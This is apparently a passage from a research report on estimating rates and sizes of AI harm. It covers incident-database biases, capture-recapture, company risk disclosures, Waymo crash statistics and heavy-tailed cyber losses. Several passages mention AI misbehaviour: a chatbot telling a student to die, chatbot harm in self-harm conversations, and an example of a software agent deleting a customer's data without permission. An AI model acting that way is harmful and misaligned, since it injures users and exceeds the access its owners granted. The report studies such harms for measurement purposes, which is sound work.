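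Another question was about wrongful arrests after a facial recognition error. The American Civil Liberties Union had documented ten US cases up to 2024, or about two a year. The closest measure of police use was about 60,000 searches by seven federal agencies over several years, but state and local police run most searches, and nobody systematically counts those. The researchers noted that the arrest and search figures were four orders of magnitude apart and left the question to experts.

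The third concerned Americans who lose money to investment scams that use deepfakes. The FBI's complaint centre received about 48,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2024, with losses of $6.57 billion, and 73,000 in 2025, with losses of $8.65 billion. In 2025, the FBI reported for the first time the number of complaints that mentioned AI, about 4,400, with losses of $632 million. One year's figure can't show a trend, and victims may not realise that a video was fake.

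Unusually, researchers have an outside estimate of the reporting probability for fraud. Surveys from 2005 to 2017 suggest that about 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints. Dividing the 4,400 complaints by 0.048 gives roughly 92,000 victims. This calculation is a useful illustration of how to correct a count, but the estimate is poor because the surveys are old, cover cheaper and more ordinary frauds, and include complaints that never reached the FBI.

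Even with a good count of victims, an analyst would need a measure of exposure to calculate a rate. Dividing by the number of American adults who use the internet, about 249 million, would only reproduce the trend in complaints, because that number has hardly changed since 2023. The number of scam attempts isn't available, and an analyst would need it to find out whether people are getting better at spotting deepfakes.

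### Whether a stable bias cancels out

Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than totals because stable biases cancel when an analyst compares two periods. This is correct as long as the probability that an incident gets reported stays the same.

It is hard to know whether the share of incidents that gets reported has stayed constant. Press attention to AI has changed a great deal since 2022, which can raise or lower the count. A newspaper that has just run a major story on chatbot suicides will probably look for more such cases. But the first lawyer to cite an invented case makes national news and the two-hundredth may go unreported, so a harm can seem to decline in the records as it becomes routine.

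The chatbot estimate gives a reason to doubt that reporting was stable. After cleaning, the AIID had two individual cases for 2024 and six for 2025. If the reporting bias cancelled out between years, bad conversations would also have tripled, but their estimated number rose only 1.7-fold. If both figures are right, a bad conversation in 2025 was about 1.8 times as likely to lead to a record as one in 2024. This could reflect more press interest, a larger share of conversations that ended in serious harm, or chance, since there were only eight cases.

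A change in the mix of harms can have the same effect, even if the press treats each kind of event as before. In the earlier example, the reporting probabilities were 74% for fatal crashes and 1.6% for unfair credit decisions. If there are 100 crashes and 900 unfair decisions in the first year, they leave about 88 records. If crashes double to 200 in the second year and unfair decisions stay at 900, they leave about 161. Total events have risen by 10%, but total records have risen by more than 80%. Separate trends for crashes and credit would avoid this error, and the SORT question helps because it requires the analyst to choose one kind of harm.

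Reporting delays make the most recent period look better than it was. In the data behind *Whose Risks Count?*, the study that pooled three incident databases, some incidents have both a date when the harm began and a later date under which a database lists them. The median gap was 117 days, and a quarter of the gaps were longer than 485 days. Mengesha and colleagues' software waits three months after a period ends before counting, which is less than the median gap. A comparison of 2025 with 2026 in early 2027 would therefore probably miss a substantial share of the incidents from 2026.

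Analysts can often learn more by asking how much reporting would have to change to reverse a result. If recorded cases have risen tenfold and exposure threefold, the frequency has risen unless the reporting probability has more than tripled. An analyst can then look for evidence of a change that large, for instance in the number of articles about the subject. If recorded cases have risen by half and exposure has doubled, a fairly small drop in the reporting probability would be enough to hide a rising frequency.

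### Whether recorded incidents set a lower bound

Although many events go unrecorded, recorded harm is a guaranteed minimum for true harm only if every record describes a real instance of the harm in question, and inclusion in the databases doesn't guarantee that. The AIID accepts alleged harms, and *Whose Risks Count?* likewise counted a harm alleged in a lawsuit or complaint as reported. If a family sues over a death and a court later finds that the chatbot did not contribute, that death should not count toward the minimum.

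Incident reports can also lack the detail needed to estimate harm. Paeth and colleagues, who edit the AIID, call uncertainty in these reports unavoidable, including uncertainty about the cause and extent of the harm. Of the 1,331 child-related incidents that Jiao and colleagues collected, 112 had reports with too little detail to determine what kind of harm an individual child had suffered.

A count exceeds the true number when mistaken records outnumber the events the database missed. This is unlikely for common, poorly covered harms. If 100,000 people lose money to deepfake scams and a database has 30 records, a few false allegations among the 30 make no practical difference. Mengesha and colleagues likewise argue that because underreporting is so severe, even a database that overcounts some incidents probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most harms.

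The argument that database counts understate harm is weakest for rare and dramatic harms, which the press covers best. Suppose a type of robot kills ten people in a year, and a database records eight of those deaths along with five others that investigators later attribute to other causes. The database then shows 13 deaths, three more than the robots caused. Duplicate records also inflate the count.

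Problems also arise when software estimates how many victims each record covers. For deepfake investment scams, a language model read 21 matching AIID records from 2025 and estimated between 23 and 970,166 victims. Only the lower figure could serve as a minimum, and only if someone checked the cases behind it. In the chatbot case, the composite reports inflated the supposed minimum for 2025 to 10,014, which had little effect only because the main estimate was hundreds of times larger.

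A defensible minimum would include only individually checked cases of established harm, and for most harms it would be far below the true total.

### Estimating what no list contains

Statisticians have a method for estimating how many events are missing from incomplete lists. Biologists use it to count fish. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then see what share of a second catch has marks. With two lists of incidents, the estimate is

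N = n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of incidents on each list, m is the number on both, and N is the estimated total. This is the simplest form of capture-recapture.

Suppose one database has 400 incidents, another has 300, and 120 appear in both. The first database contains 120 of the second's 300 incidents, or 40%. If it also contains 40% of all incidents, the total is 400 / 0.4 = 1,000. The two databases together hold 580 different incidents (400 + 300 − 120), so an estimated 420 are in neither.

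The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that an incident's presence on one list makes it neither more nor less likely to be on the other. AI incident databases violate this assumption because they draw on largely the same news coverage. Suppose again that 1,000 incidents happen, but the press covers only 500 of them. One database finds 400 of the 500 and the other finds 300, each picking at random from what the press has covered. They will now share about 240 incidents, because the first database has 80% of everything the second could find. The formula gives

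400 × 300 / 240 = 500

The estimate is half the true total. It correctly counts the incidents that the press covered, but the other 500 could not have appeared on either list, and nothing in the data shows that they exist. Adding a third database drawn from the same newspapers wouldn't help.

Differences between incidents also bias the estimate downward. A fatal crash is likely to be on both lists and a minor one on neither, so the overlap is larger than it would be if all crashes were equally visible. Other errors push the estimate up. If the analyst fails to match half of the 120 shared incidents, perhaps because one list gives the date of the event and the other the date of the lawsuit, the overlap falls to 60 and the estimate doubles to 2,000. The estimate would also rise if each database tended to omit incidents that the other already covered.

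Researchers in other fields have run into these limits. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), a dataset of aviation accidents, describes a plan to estimate missing accidents by comparing the dataset with two worldwide compilations. The plan failed because the dataset already included records from both compilations, so the overlap would only have reflected that copying. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) uses several reporting systems to estimate how many deadly incidents none of them recorded. It groups incidents, for example by time period or region, and estimates the missing number in each group. This grouping would also suit AI incidents, because it avoids treating well-covered and poorly covered events alike.

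One application within AI estimates the number of actions by software agents rather than incidents. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) set up a system in which logging software crashes caused several logs to lose entries, while a separate program kept the true count. The method's 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of the 277 runs that passed the integrity checks. This result depended on including a record of what the agents had changed by the end of the run, which is a different kind of evidence from an activity log. With only the two activity logs, which the experiment interrupted at the same moments, the interval contained the true number in 10 of the 277 runs. In related tests with simulated losses, the estimates also went wrong with no sign of it in the output.

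Two news-based incident databases have much the same problem as the two activity logs, because both databases miss incidents that the press doesn't cover. Mengesha and colleagues cite an epidemiological paper on capture-recapture but don't use the method in their own estimates. To apply it to AI harm, an analyst would need at least one list whose entries don't depend on press coverage, such as hospital records, insurance claims or companies' own reports.

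### What companies tell their investors

Companies often know about their own failures before journalists do. Firms listed in the United States must describe their material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important, in public filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). *Whose Risks Count?*, published in November 2026, tested how well these filings reflect AI harm.

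The researchers started with the 9,001 incidents in their pooled data and collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed the AI systems involved. For 1,901 incidents, they had filings from before and after the incident. They sorted incidents and filings by 24 types of risk, mostly with language models, and checked whether the company had ever disclosed the type of risk that led to the incident.

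For half of the incidents (950 of 1,901), the company did not disclose the risk type before the event or in its next filing. Companies disclosed the risk type for 67% of system failures, such as crashes and false chatbot answers, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation and damage to the information ecosystem. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had already warned investors about "harmful content". The same month, changes to Google's search algorithm cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%, and Alphabet did not mention a risk of that type in any filing before or after.

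A general warning was enough to count as disclosure, so the 67% doesn't mean that companies reported two thirds of their system failures. Almost half of the valid matches in a sample rested on a broad sentence about the company's AI. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%. Amazon's filings named no AI harm before or after a warehouse robot punctured a can of bear repellent.

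The results are fairly robust to the choice of categories. With seven broad risk types instead of 24, the undisclosed share falls from 50% to 42%, and if a warning about any AI harm counts as disclosure, it falls to 26%. But the 1,901 incidents in the comparison are not typical of all 9,001. Three quarters of the 9,001 involved no SEC-registered company, so the comparison excludes OpenAI, Anthropic and TikTok as well as most scammers. Deliberate misuse made up 43% of all incidents but only 8% of those in the comparison.

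The filings also don't provide the independent list that capture-recapture needs. The researchers started with incidents already in the databases and looked for them in the filings, so they couldn't find harms that companies disclosed but the press missed. Searching the filings first would probably yield a short list, because companies reported so few of the known incidents. That list would also favour large, expensive failures, which the press also covers.

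The number of risk warnings in company filings would be a poor substitute for an incident count. The share of companies with a current filing that warned of some harm from AI rose from 13% at the end of 2022 to 57% by the third quarter of 2026. But when a company first warned of a type of risk, it had been involved in a recorded incident of that type during the previous year only 6% of the time. More than a quarter of these first warnings came in the first three months of 2024, the first season of annual reports after ChatGPT had been public for a full year.

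## Driverless cars: a case where harm rates can be measured

For most kinds of AI harm, an analyst has to guess the exposure, the reporting probability or both. Driverless taxis in the United States are an exception, because federal rules require their operators to report crashes and one operator, Waymo, publishes how far its cars drive. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

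### What companies must report

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, issued its Standing General Order on crash reporting in June 2021 and has amended it three times. The order applies to listed companies that make or operate vehicles with either of two kinds of automation. An automated driving system, such as Waymo's, does all the driving, at least in certain places and conditions. A "Level 2" driver assistance system can steer, brake and accelerate, but a human has to watch the road the whole time.

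Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company must report a crash if the automation was running at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, even if the system handed back control at the last moment. The duty begins when the company receives notice of the crash, which can be a news story, a customer complaint or a lawsuit, even if nobody has verified it.

| Result of the crash | Deadline | Systems covered |
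|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | 5 days after notice | Both kinds |
| A vehicle towed away | 5 days after notice | Automated driving only |
| Other damage above $1,000, or less if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle | 15th of the next month | Automated driving only |

Companies that fail to report risk fines of up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

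The third amendment, which took effect on 16 June 2025, gave companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. It dropped many minor collisions, which operators of automated driving systems previously had to report however small the damage. It also ended most duplicate reporting. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reduced 1,692 earlier records to 977 separate incidents. The number of raw reports therefore changes abruptly in June 2025 for reasons unrelated to safety. According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, reporting now takes companies about 19,208 hours a year in total, roughly the working time of ten people.

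The amendment may also have opened a small gap in the injury data. Waymo states that operators must report every crash in which anyone alleges an injury, but the text of the order doesn't require that. None of its criteria covers a crash in which another driver bumps a stationary Waymo, causes $500 of damage and leaves a passenger with a sore neck but no need for a hospital. Waymo may report such crashes anyway, but rear-end collisions are its most common type of injury crash, so the count could drop noticeably if it stopped.

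### From miles to a human benchmark

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* collects crash reports but doesn't require companies to disclose how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. Teoh and colleagues found 64 crashes involving driverless Waymo cars between 2021 and 2024 that a person might have reported to the police, and 41 involving those of its former competitor Cruise. They could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because they had no usable mileage for Cruise.

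Waymo's researchers judge its crash rate by estimating how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same miles. They start with police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. They keep only passenger vehicles and exclude freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little.

The researchers then correct for crashes that drivers never reported. An NHTSA study estimated that 32% of injury crashes don't reach the police. If police records contain the other 68%, the true number is the recorded number divided by 0.68, which is 47% higher. Finally, they give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, since dense districts have more crashes per mile.

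The benchmark has to count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. When two human drivers collide, there is one crash but two crashed vehicles, and the official mileage includes the miles of both. Waymo's mileage covers only its own cars. In 2022, US police recorded 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, so comparing Waymo with the lower figure would make its cars look much worse than they are.

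The results through June 2026 are below. The counts are derived from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes, and the intervals are calculated from those counts.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Human benchmark, same miles | Waymo rate per million miles (95% interval) | Benchmark rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 (0.58 to 0.78) | 3.77 | 82% |
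| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 (0.23 to 0.37) | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 (0.002 to 0.03) | 0.21 | 95% |

The correction for unreported crashes affects only the first row. It uses a national estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, which Waymo acknowledges may not fit every city. If human drivers reported every injury crash, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower, instead of 82%.

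### How much chance matters

If Waymo's cars drove the same miles again with the same software, they probably wouldn't have exactly 183 injury crashes. When crashes happen independently and at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, in which the chance of exactly k crashes is

P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

where μ is the expected number. The standard deviation is the square root of μ, so a quick 95% interval for a large count is the count plus or minus 1.96 times its square root. For 183 crashes, this gives about 156 to 210.

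Waymo uses an exact method instead. The lower limit is the value of μ that gives a 2.5% chance of 183 or more crashes, and the upper limit is the value that gives a 2.5% chance of 183 or fewer. The interval is about 157 to 212 crashes, or 0.58 to 0.78 per million miles. Even the upper limit is 79% below the benchmark.

The quick method is unreliable for small counts. For three serious crashes, it gives an interval that starts below zero, while the exact method gives 0.6 to 8.8. Compared with the 58 such crashes expected of human drivers, the exact interval corresponds to a reduction of 85% to 99%. These intervals account only for chance in Waymo's count, not for errors in the benchmark. Waymo also leaves a crash out of this category if it can't obtain the police report in time, and one or two missing reports would matter when the count is three.

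When the count is zero, there is a convenient shortcut called the rule of three. If the true rate is r per mile, the chance of no events in n miles is e^(−rn). That chance falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is

r = 3 / n

Waymo reports 100% fewer crashes with serious injury or death in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, but the strength of the evidence differs by city. In Los Angeles, its cars drove 67.1 million miles without such a crash. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.045 crashes per million miles, well below the human benchmark of 0.15. In Austin, they drove 21.1 million miles, and the upper bound of 0.14 is only slightly below the benchmark of 0.17. In Atlanta, they drove only 8.6 million miles, so the upper bound is 0.35, which is above the benchmark of 0.22. Human drivers would be expected to have about two serious crashes over that distance,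 and would have about a 15% chance of having none.

### What 270 million miles can show about deaths

Roughly 1.1 to 1.2 people die on US roads for every 100 million miles driven. At that rate, we would expect about three deaths over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. If Waymo's cars had been in no fatal crashes, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 1.1 per 100 million miles, so even that record would barely show that they were safer than the national average.

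However, the national death rate is a poor benchmark, because it includes rural roads and freeways and counts deaths instead of vehicles involved in fatal crashes. Teoh and colleagues provide a closer comparison, using surface streets in four areas where Waymo operated. Human drivers there were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times in about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At this rate, we would expect about six involvements over Waymo's mileage. If there had been none, the upper bound of 1.1 would be half the human rate, which would be good evidence that Waymo's cars were involved in fatal crashes less often than human drivers.

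Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes and says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. Any fatal crashes should be among its three crashes with serious injury or death. The 95% interval for Waymo's fatal crash rate would narrowly exclude the human rate if one of the three was fatal, but would include it if two or three were. To demonstrate a reduction in fatal crashes as large as the one for injuries, Waymo's cars would have to drive about 750 million miles without a fatal crash.

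Teoh and colleagues' study covers about 50 million Waymo miles without a fatal crash, which gives a ratio to the human rate of 0.00. This is weak evidence that Waymo's rate is lower, because human drivers would be expected to have only 1.1 fatal involvements over that distance and would have about a one in three chance of having none.

### Liability claims as a second measure

Insurance claims are another way to compare Waymo with human drivers, and they don't depend on whether anyone called the police. A study led by the reinsurer Swiss Re (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, 2024) compared rates of liability claims, in which someone else seeks compensation for injury or damage. Over 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76% fewer property damage claims per mile than human drivers and no bodily injury claims. By the rule of three, having no injury claims over that distance is still consistent with a rate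 of up to 0.8 per million miles.

A later study covered 25 million miles and added a second human benchmark, limited to cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which usually have better safety features. As Waymo summarises the results, the differences were all statistically significant:

| Waymo compared with | Property damage claims | Bodily injury claims |
|---|---|---|
| All human-driven vehicles | 88% fewer | 92% fewer |
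| Newer human-driven vehicles | 86% fewer | 90% fewer |

Newer cars therefore account for little of Waymo's advantage. The reduction in injury claims is also larger than the reduction in injury crashes, perhaps because liability claims partly reflect who was at fault. Waymo's crash count includes every collision, even when another driver runs into a stopped taxi. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was the main contributor in only five of its 64 crashes, and possibly in five more. An estimate of the harm driverless cars cause would be lower than a count of the harmful crashes they are in.

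### Objections and Waymo's replies

One objection is that Waymo's own employees produced the analysis. Waymo replies that peer-reviewed journals have published its methods and that anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. The Swiss Re study doesn't fully answer the objection, because three of its six authors also co-wrote Waymo's crash papers.

The IIHS study is a better check because its researchers used a different method. Teoh and colleagues removed minor crashes from the driverless total instead of adding unreported crashes to the human total. They read descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they kept the "maybe" cases. Waymo's remaining crash rate was 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06 (95% interval 60% to 75%). Its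 injury crash rate was 81% lower, which is close to Waymo's own result but based on only 14 crashes. But the IIHS researchers also relied on Waymo's mileage. If Waymo overstated its miles, both studies would make its cars look safer than they are.

Matching the driving conditions is harder, and in San Francisco the choice of benchmark makes a large difference. Waymo's benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the benchmark in the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues is 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of the gap. Most of the rest probably comes from geography, because the IIHS study averages over the whole urban area while Waymo gives more weight to the dense districts where its taxis drive. Waymo's injury crash rate is 90% below its own benchmark and 76% below the IIHS one. For all police-reportable crashes, the IIHS study found a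 reduction of only 35% in San Francisco, though Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests that this may reflect inconsistencies in what counts as reportable.

Neither study could match Waymo's driving with human driving by time of day or speed limit, because nobody publishes human mileage in that detail. In the IIHS data, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. If Waymo drives more at night, when crash rates are higher, the comparison is unfair to Waymo. But nearly half of its crashes were on streets with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. If its taxis spend more time on slow streets, that could make its serious injury rate look better.

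The human benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo says it wants to measure how its cars affect current road safety, and this is the right comparison for estimating harm. The comparison doesn't show that the cars are as safe as a sober, attentive driver, and there are no separate mileage figures for such drivers.

Driverless taxis also often travel empty, so there may be nobody inside to injure. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymos that crashed had no occupants. Waymo points out that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, including pedestrians and people in other cars. Its airbag results are a more convincing reply, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes in which airbags deployed were also down by 82%.

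Waymo updates its software regularly, so the 82% is an average over many versions. Waymo replies that recent miles carry the most weight and that splitting the data would leave too few crashes in each part. Its mileage has grown quickly. The total had passed 220 million in March 2026, according to Quartz (2026), so its cars drove up to 50 million miles in the next three months, about as many as in the whole IIHS study period.

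But an average over so many miles can easily hide a bad update. If one version drove 10 million miles at the human crash rate, it would add about 31 injury crashes, and the overall reduction would fall only from 82% to 79%. The data are good evidence about Waymo's record so far, but they would be slow to show that its latest version had become dangerous.

### Which conditions hold for other AI systems

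Waymo's crash rate is measurable because a crash is a recognisable event, the operator has to report it, someone measures how much the cars drive, and human drivers provide a comparison group.

Level 2 driver assistance shows that compulsory reports alone are not enough to measure harm rates. The same order covers these systems, but most of the cars are privately owned, and a manufacturer may never learn of a crash or find out whether the system was on. NHTSA warns that a company whose cars transmit more data may report more crashes for that reason alone. Companies also don't have to disclose how many miles drivers cover with the system running. The reports can therefore help identify possible defects, but not calculate a crash rate.

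The other AI systems in the table fall further short.

| Condition | Chatbots and self-harm | Hiring systems | Software agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognisable event | Partly: a death is clear, but the chatbot's role may not be | Rarely: one rejected applicant can't tell bias from a fair decision | Often: the owner will notice a deleted database |
| Compulsory reports | Only for narrow classes of serious harm, and not public | Only for serious incidents in the EU, and not public | Only for narrow classes of serious harm, and not public |
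| Measured exposure | Companies have logs but publish little | Employers can count applicants, but there is no public total | Companies have logs but publish little |
| Comparison group | Hard to find | Human recruiters, or similar applicants from another group | Human programmers, if someone counted their mistakes |

Finding a suitable comparison group is especially hard for chatbots. People who discuss suicide with a chatbot are already at higher risk than the general population, so a higher suicide rate among them wouldn't show that the chatbot had caused harm. An analyst would need to know what happened to similar people who didn't use one. Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate the rate of bad responses per conversation, which requires no comparison group but doesn't measure how many of those responses led to injury or death.

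Harm from a hiring system may become visible only when someone compares many decisions. If the system rejects equally qualified applicants from one group more often, the difference in rejection rates measures the harm, even though nobody can say which individuals were affected. An employer or auditor with access to the applications could calculate that difference, but news reports and individual complaints couldn't supply the data.

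Among other AI systems, software agents are probably the most like driverless cars in how well their harm rates could be measured, at least for a narrowly defined event such as deleting a customer's data without permission. The customer would usually notice the deletion, and the company that runs the agent could count its sessions. But a session may be a two-minute edit or a full day of work with access to a live database, so sessions would measure exposure more crudely than miles do for cars.

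## Estimating loss sizes when a few events dominate

Estimating an expected loss requires the average size of a loss as well as a well-measured rate of harm. Averages are easy to estimate when events are of similar size. If a hundred car repairs cost between $1,000 and $5,000 each, the next hundred will probably have almost the same average. But a few enormous losses make up much of the total from cyber incidents, so the average depends on whether the records happen to include them. Too few AI losses have known sums so far for a proper analysis, but researchers have studied thousands of cyber losses.

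### A mean far above the typical loss

Advisen, a company that supplies data to insurers, has one of the most comprehensive collections of cyber losses. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (Shevchenko, Jang and colleagues, 2022) analysed its records of 132,126 events between 2008 and 2020. The size of the loss was available for only 4,667 of them, or 3.5%.

Of these losses, 85% were below $2 million, 1.4% exceeded $100 million, and 0.17%, or about eight, exceeded $1 billion. The largest 0.5%, about 23 events, cost roughly as much as all the others combined. A database that missed only those events would capture about half of the total loss, even though it included 99.5% of the events.

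The paper gives a median loss of $108,000 and a mean of $16.8 million, about 160 times as high. Both figures seem to come from a smooth curve the researchers fitted to the data. Their averages for each type of event imply a mean of about $10.8 million for the recorded losses themselves, still about 100 times the median. On either figure, roughly nine in ten losses are smaller than the mean.

The mean loss also varies by type of event. It was $520,000 for 137 cases of extortion and $469 million for 11 cases of widespread hacking or identity theft. Shevchenko and colleagues found no clear relationship between the size of a loss and the number of data records affected, so an analyst can't use the number of records, which is often public, to estimate an unreported loss.

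### How the tail index determines the mean

The simplest model of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution. If m is the smallest possible loss, the chance that a loss exceeds x is

P(loss > x) = (m / x)^a

where a is the tail index. A lower index means a heavier tail. When a is 1, half as many losses exceed $2 million as exceed $1 million, and half as many again exceed $4 million. Losses between $2 million and $4 million are then half as common as those between $1 million and $2 million but twice as large, so both groups add the same amount to the total. The same is true of every further doubling, and the mean has no finite value.

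When a is greater than 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and the mean is

mean = a × m / (a − 1)

With m = $10,000, the mean is about $43,000 for an index of 1.3, about $110,000 for an index of 1.1, and infinite for an index of 0.9. A fairly small change in the index can therefore determine whether the mean is finite.

Real losses are finite because the amount of money that can be lost is limited. In practice, an infinite mean implies that the average of the recorded losses never stabilizes. It drifts for years and then jumps when a loss exceeds all previous ones.

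This also undermines pooling many independent risks, the usual way to make losses predictable. *Aggregate Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age* (Pal, Huang and colleagues, 2021) compares three standard distributions. The average of 100 losses has a tenth of the spread of a single loss under the normal distribution, the same spread under the Cauchy distribution (index 1), and 100 times the spread under the Lévy distribution (index one half). An insurer facing Lévy-distributed losses would make its position worse by selling more policies.

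### How many large losses an estimate needs

The usual way to estimate the index is the Hill estimator. The analyst chooses a threshold u, takes the k losses above it, and calculates

1 / a = (1 / k) × sum of ln(loss / u)

Suppose five losses exceed a threshold of $10,000: $12,000, $15,000, $22,000, $50,000 and $300,000. The natural logarithms of their ratios to the threshold add up to 6.39, for an average of 1.28. The estimate of a is the reciprocal of that average, about 0.78. Leaving out the $300,000 loss would raise a to about 1.34 and change the estimated mean from infinite to finite.

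The standard error of the estimate is approximately a divided by the square root of k. With 25 tail losses and an estimate of 1.1, the standard error is 1.1 / 5 = 0.22, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.67 to 1.53. The interval includes 1, so we can't tell from these data whether the mean is finite. If the estimate stayed at 1.1, raising the lower end of the interval above 1 would take about 465 tail losses.

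The choice of threshold adds uncertainty that the standard error does not include. A high threshold leaves few losses for the estimate, but lowering it brings in ordinary losses, which may follow a different pattern from the extreme ones.

### What the cyber studies found

In *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*, Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021) also used the Advisen data, but kept only the 3,792 losses with full information on the company's revenue and number of employees. They calculated Hill estimates for each type of event and each business sector at a range of thresholds. Most of the estimates were below 0.5, and they concluded that cyber losses "by and large" follow distributions with an infinite mean.

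They then fitted a generalised Pareto distribution, a flexible curve whose upper end behaves like a Pareto tail, and let its index vary with time and with the company's size, sector and location. Many of these factors appeared to matter. But when the researchers replaced each loss with its rank, which removed the differences in size between losses, few factors remained significant, probably because a handful of extreme losses had driven the earlier results.

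The thresholds are a reason to doubt that the mean is infinite. For most types of event, Malavasi and colleagues fitted the curve to nearly all the losses, including a loss of about $50. An index estimated that way describes how widely losses vary in general, and is much less informative about the few large losses that determine the mean.

The lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the losses follow a bell curve, fits such data similarly but has a finite mean. Early studies of data breaches, which measured size by the number of exposed records, disagreed over whether breaches followed this distribution or a power law, the kind of tail that the Pareto distribution has. The Advisen studies show why the question is hard to settle. Shevchenko and colleagues fitted a lognormal curve to the losses, and its steepness at any point can be converted into an equivalent Pareto index. The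 index is about 0.55 where the largest 10% of losses begin, 0.84 where the largest 1% begin, and above 1 only for losses of about $1 billion or more. Below that point, the lognormal curve is easy to mistake for a tail with an infinite mean, and only about eight recorded losses were above it.

More data helps, but it doesn't remove the problem. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz, 2022) uses 208,037 cybercrime complaints made to the Gendarmerie, the French police force that covers rural areas and the outskirts of cities. Of these, 60,985 listed a financial loss. The median loss was €522 and the mean was €3,477, much lower than in the Advisen data, because most complaints came from individuals.

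The researchers modelled the frequency of losses above €10,000 as a Poisson process and the size of those losses with a generalised Pareto distribution. Such losses occurred about 200 times a quarter, with no clear trend. Three methods gave different estimates of the tail index, although it should have been easy to estimate from 2,994 tail losses.

| Method | Tail index | 95% range | Mean tail loss by the Pareto formula |
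|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own algorithm | 1.24 | 1.21 to 1.26 | €52,000 |
| Hill estimator | 1.04 | 1.00 to 1.08 | €260,000 |
| Maximum likelihood | 1.02 | 0.97 to 1.08 | €510,000 |

The range for the Hill estimate comes from the standard error formula. (The paper gives a much wider range, equivalent to 0.73 to 1.82, which is more consistent with about 20 losses than with 2,994.) The range for the researchers' algorithm doesn't overlap with either of the others, so the choice of method affects the estimate more than chance does here.

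Dacorogna and colleagues prefer 1.24 because that curve fits the very largest losses best. The recorded sums offer limited support for this choice. All the losses of at least €500 added up to about €206 million, so the 2,994 largest can't have averaged more than €69,000, but samples from a very heavy tail usually miss the rare losses that would raise the average. The preferred model also underestimates losses nearer the middle of the tail. It predicts that one loss in 200 will exceed 13 times the mean, but in the data one in 200 exceeded 25 times the mean.

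Recording errors can also affect the tail. The researchers checked the 1,100 largest complaints by hand and found that the most common mistake was a missing decimal point, which turned €500.00 into €50,000. In a large dataset, one such error hardly changes the median, but it adds a false loss to the tail.

They conclude that the mean is finite and that cyber risk, as seen in these complaints, is insurable. This conclusion is reasonable for losses reported mostly by individuals, but it doesn't apply to the losses of a multinational company.

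### Why an insurer can price a capped policy

An insurer rarely promises to pay the whole of a loss. If a policy has a limit of L, the insurer needs only the limited expected loss, which is the mean after cutting off every loss at L. For a Pareto distribution this is

limited expected loss = m + m / (a − 1) × [1 − (m / L)^(a − 1)]

for any index other than 1. The table uses the earlier minimum loss of $10,000.

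| Maximum loss counted | a = 1.3 | a = 1.1 | a = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $37,000 | $51,000 | $80,000 |
| $200 million | $42,000 | $73,000 | $179,000 |
| $20 billion | $43,000 | $87,000 | $337,000 |
| No maximum | $43,000 | $110,000 | Infinite |

With a limit of $2 million, the highest estimate is only about twice the lowest. If 2% of firms have a loss each year, the insurer expects to pay between $730 and $1,600 per firm. It can charge for the higher figure and add a margin without knowing which index is right. Reinsurers, who insure the insurers, also use limits. According to Dacorogna and colleagues, they offer only limited cover when the index is 1 or less, because the limit makes their expected loss finite.

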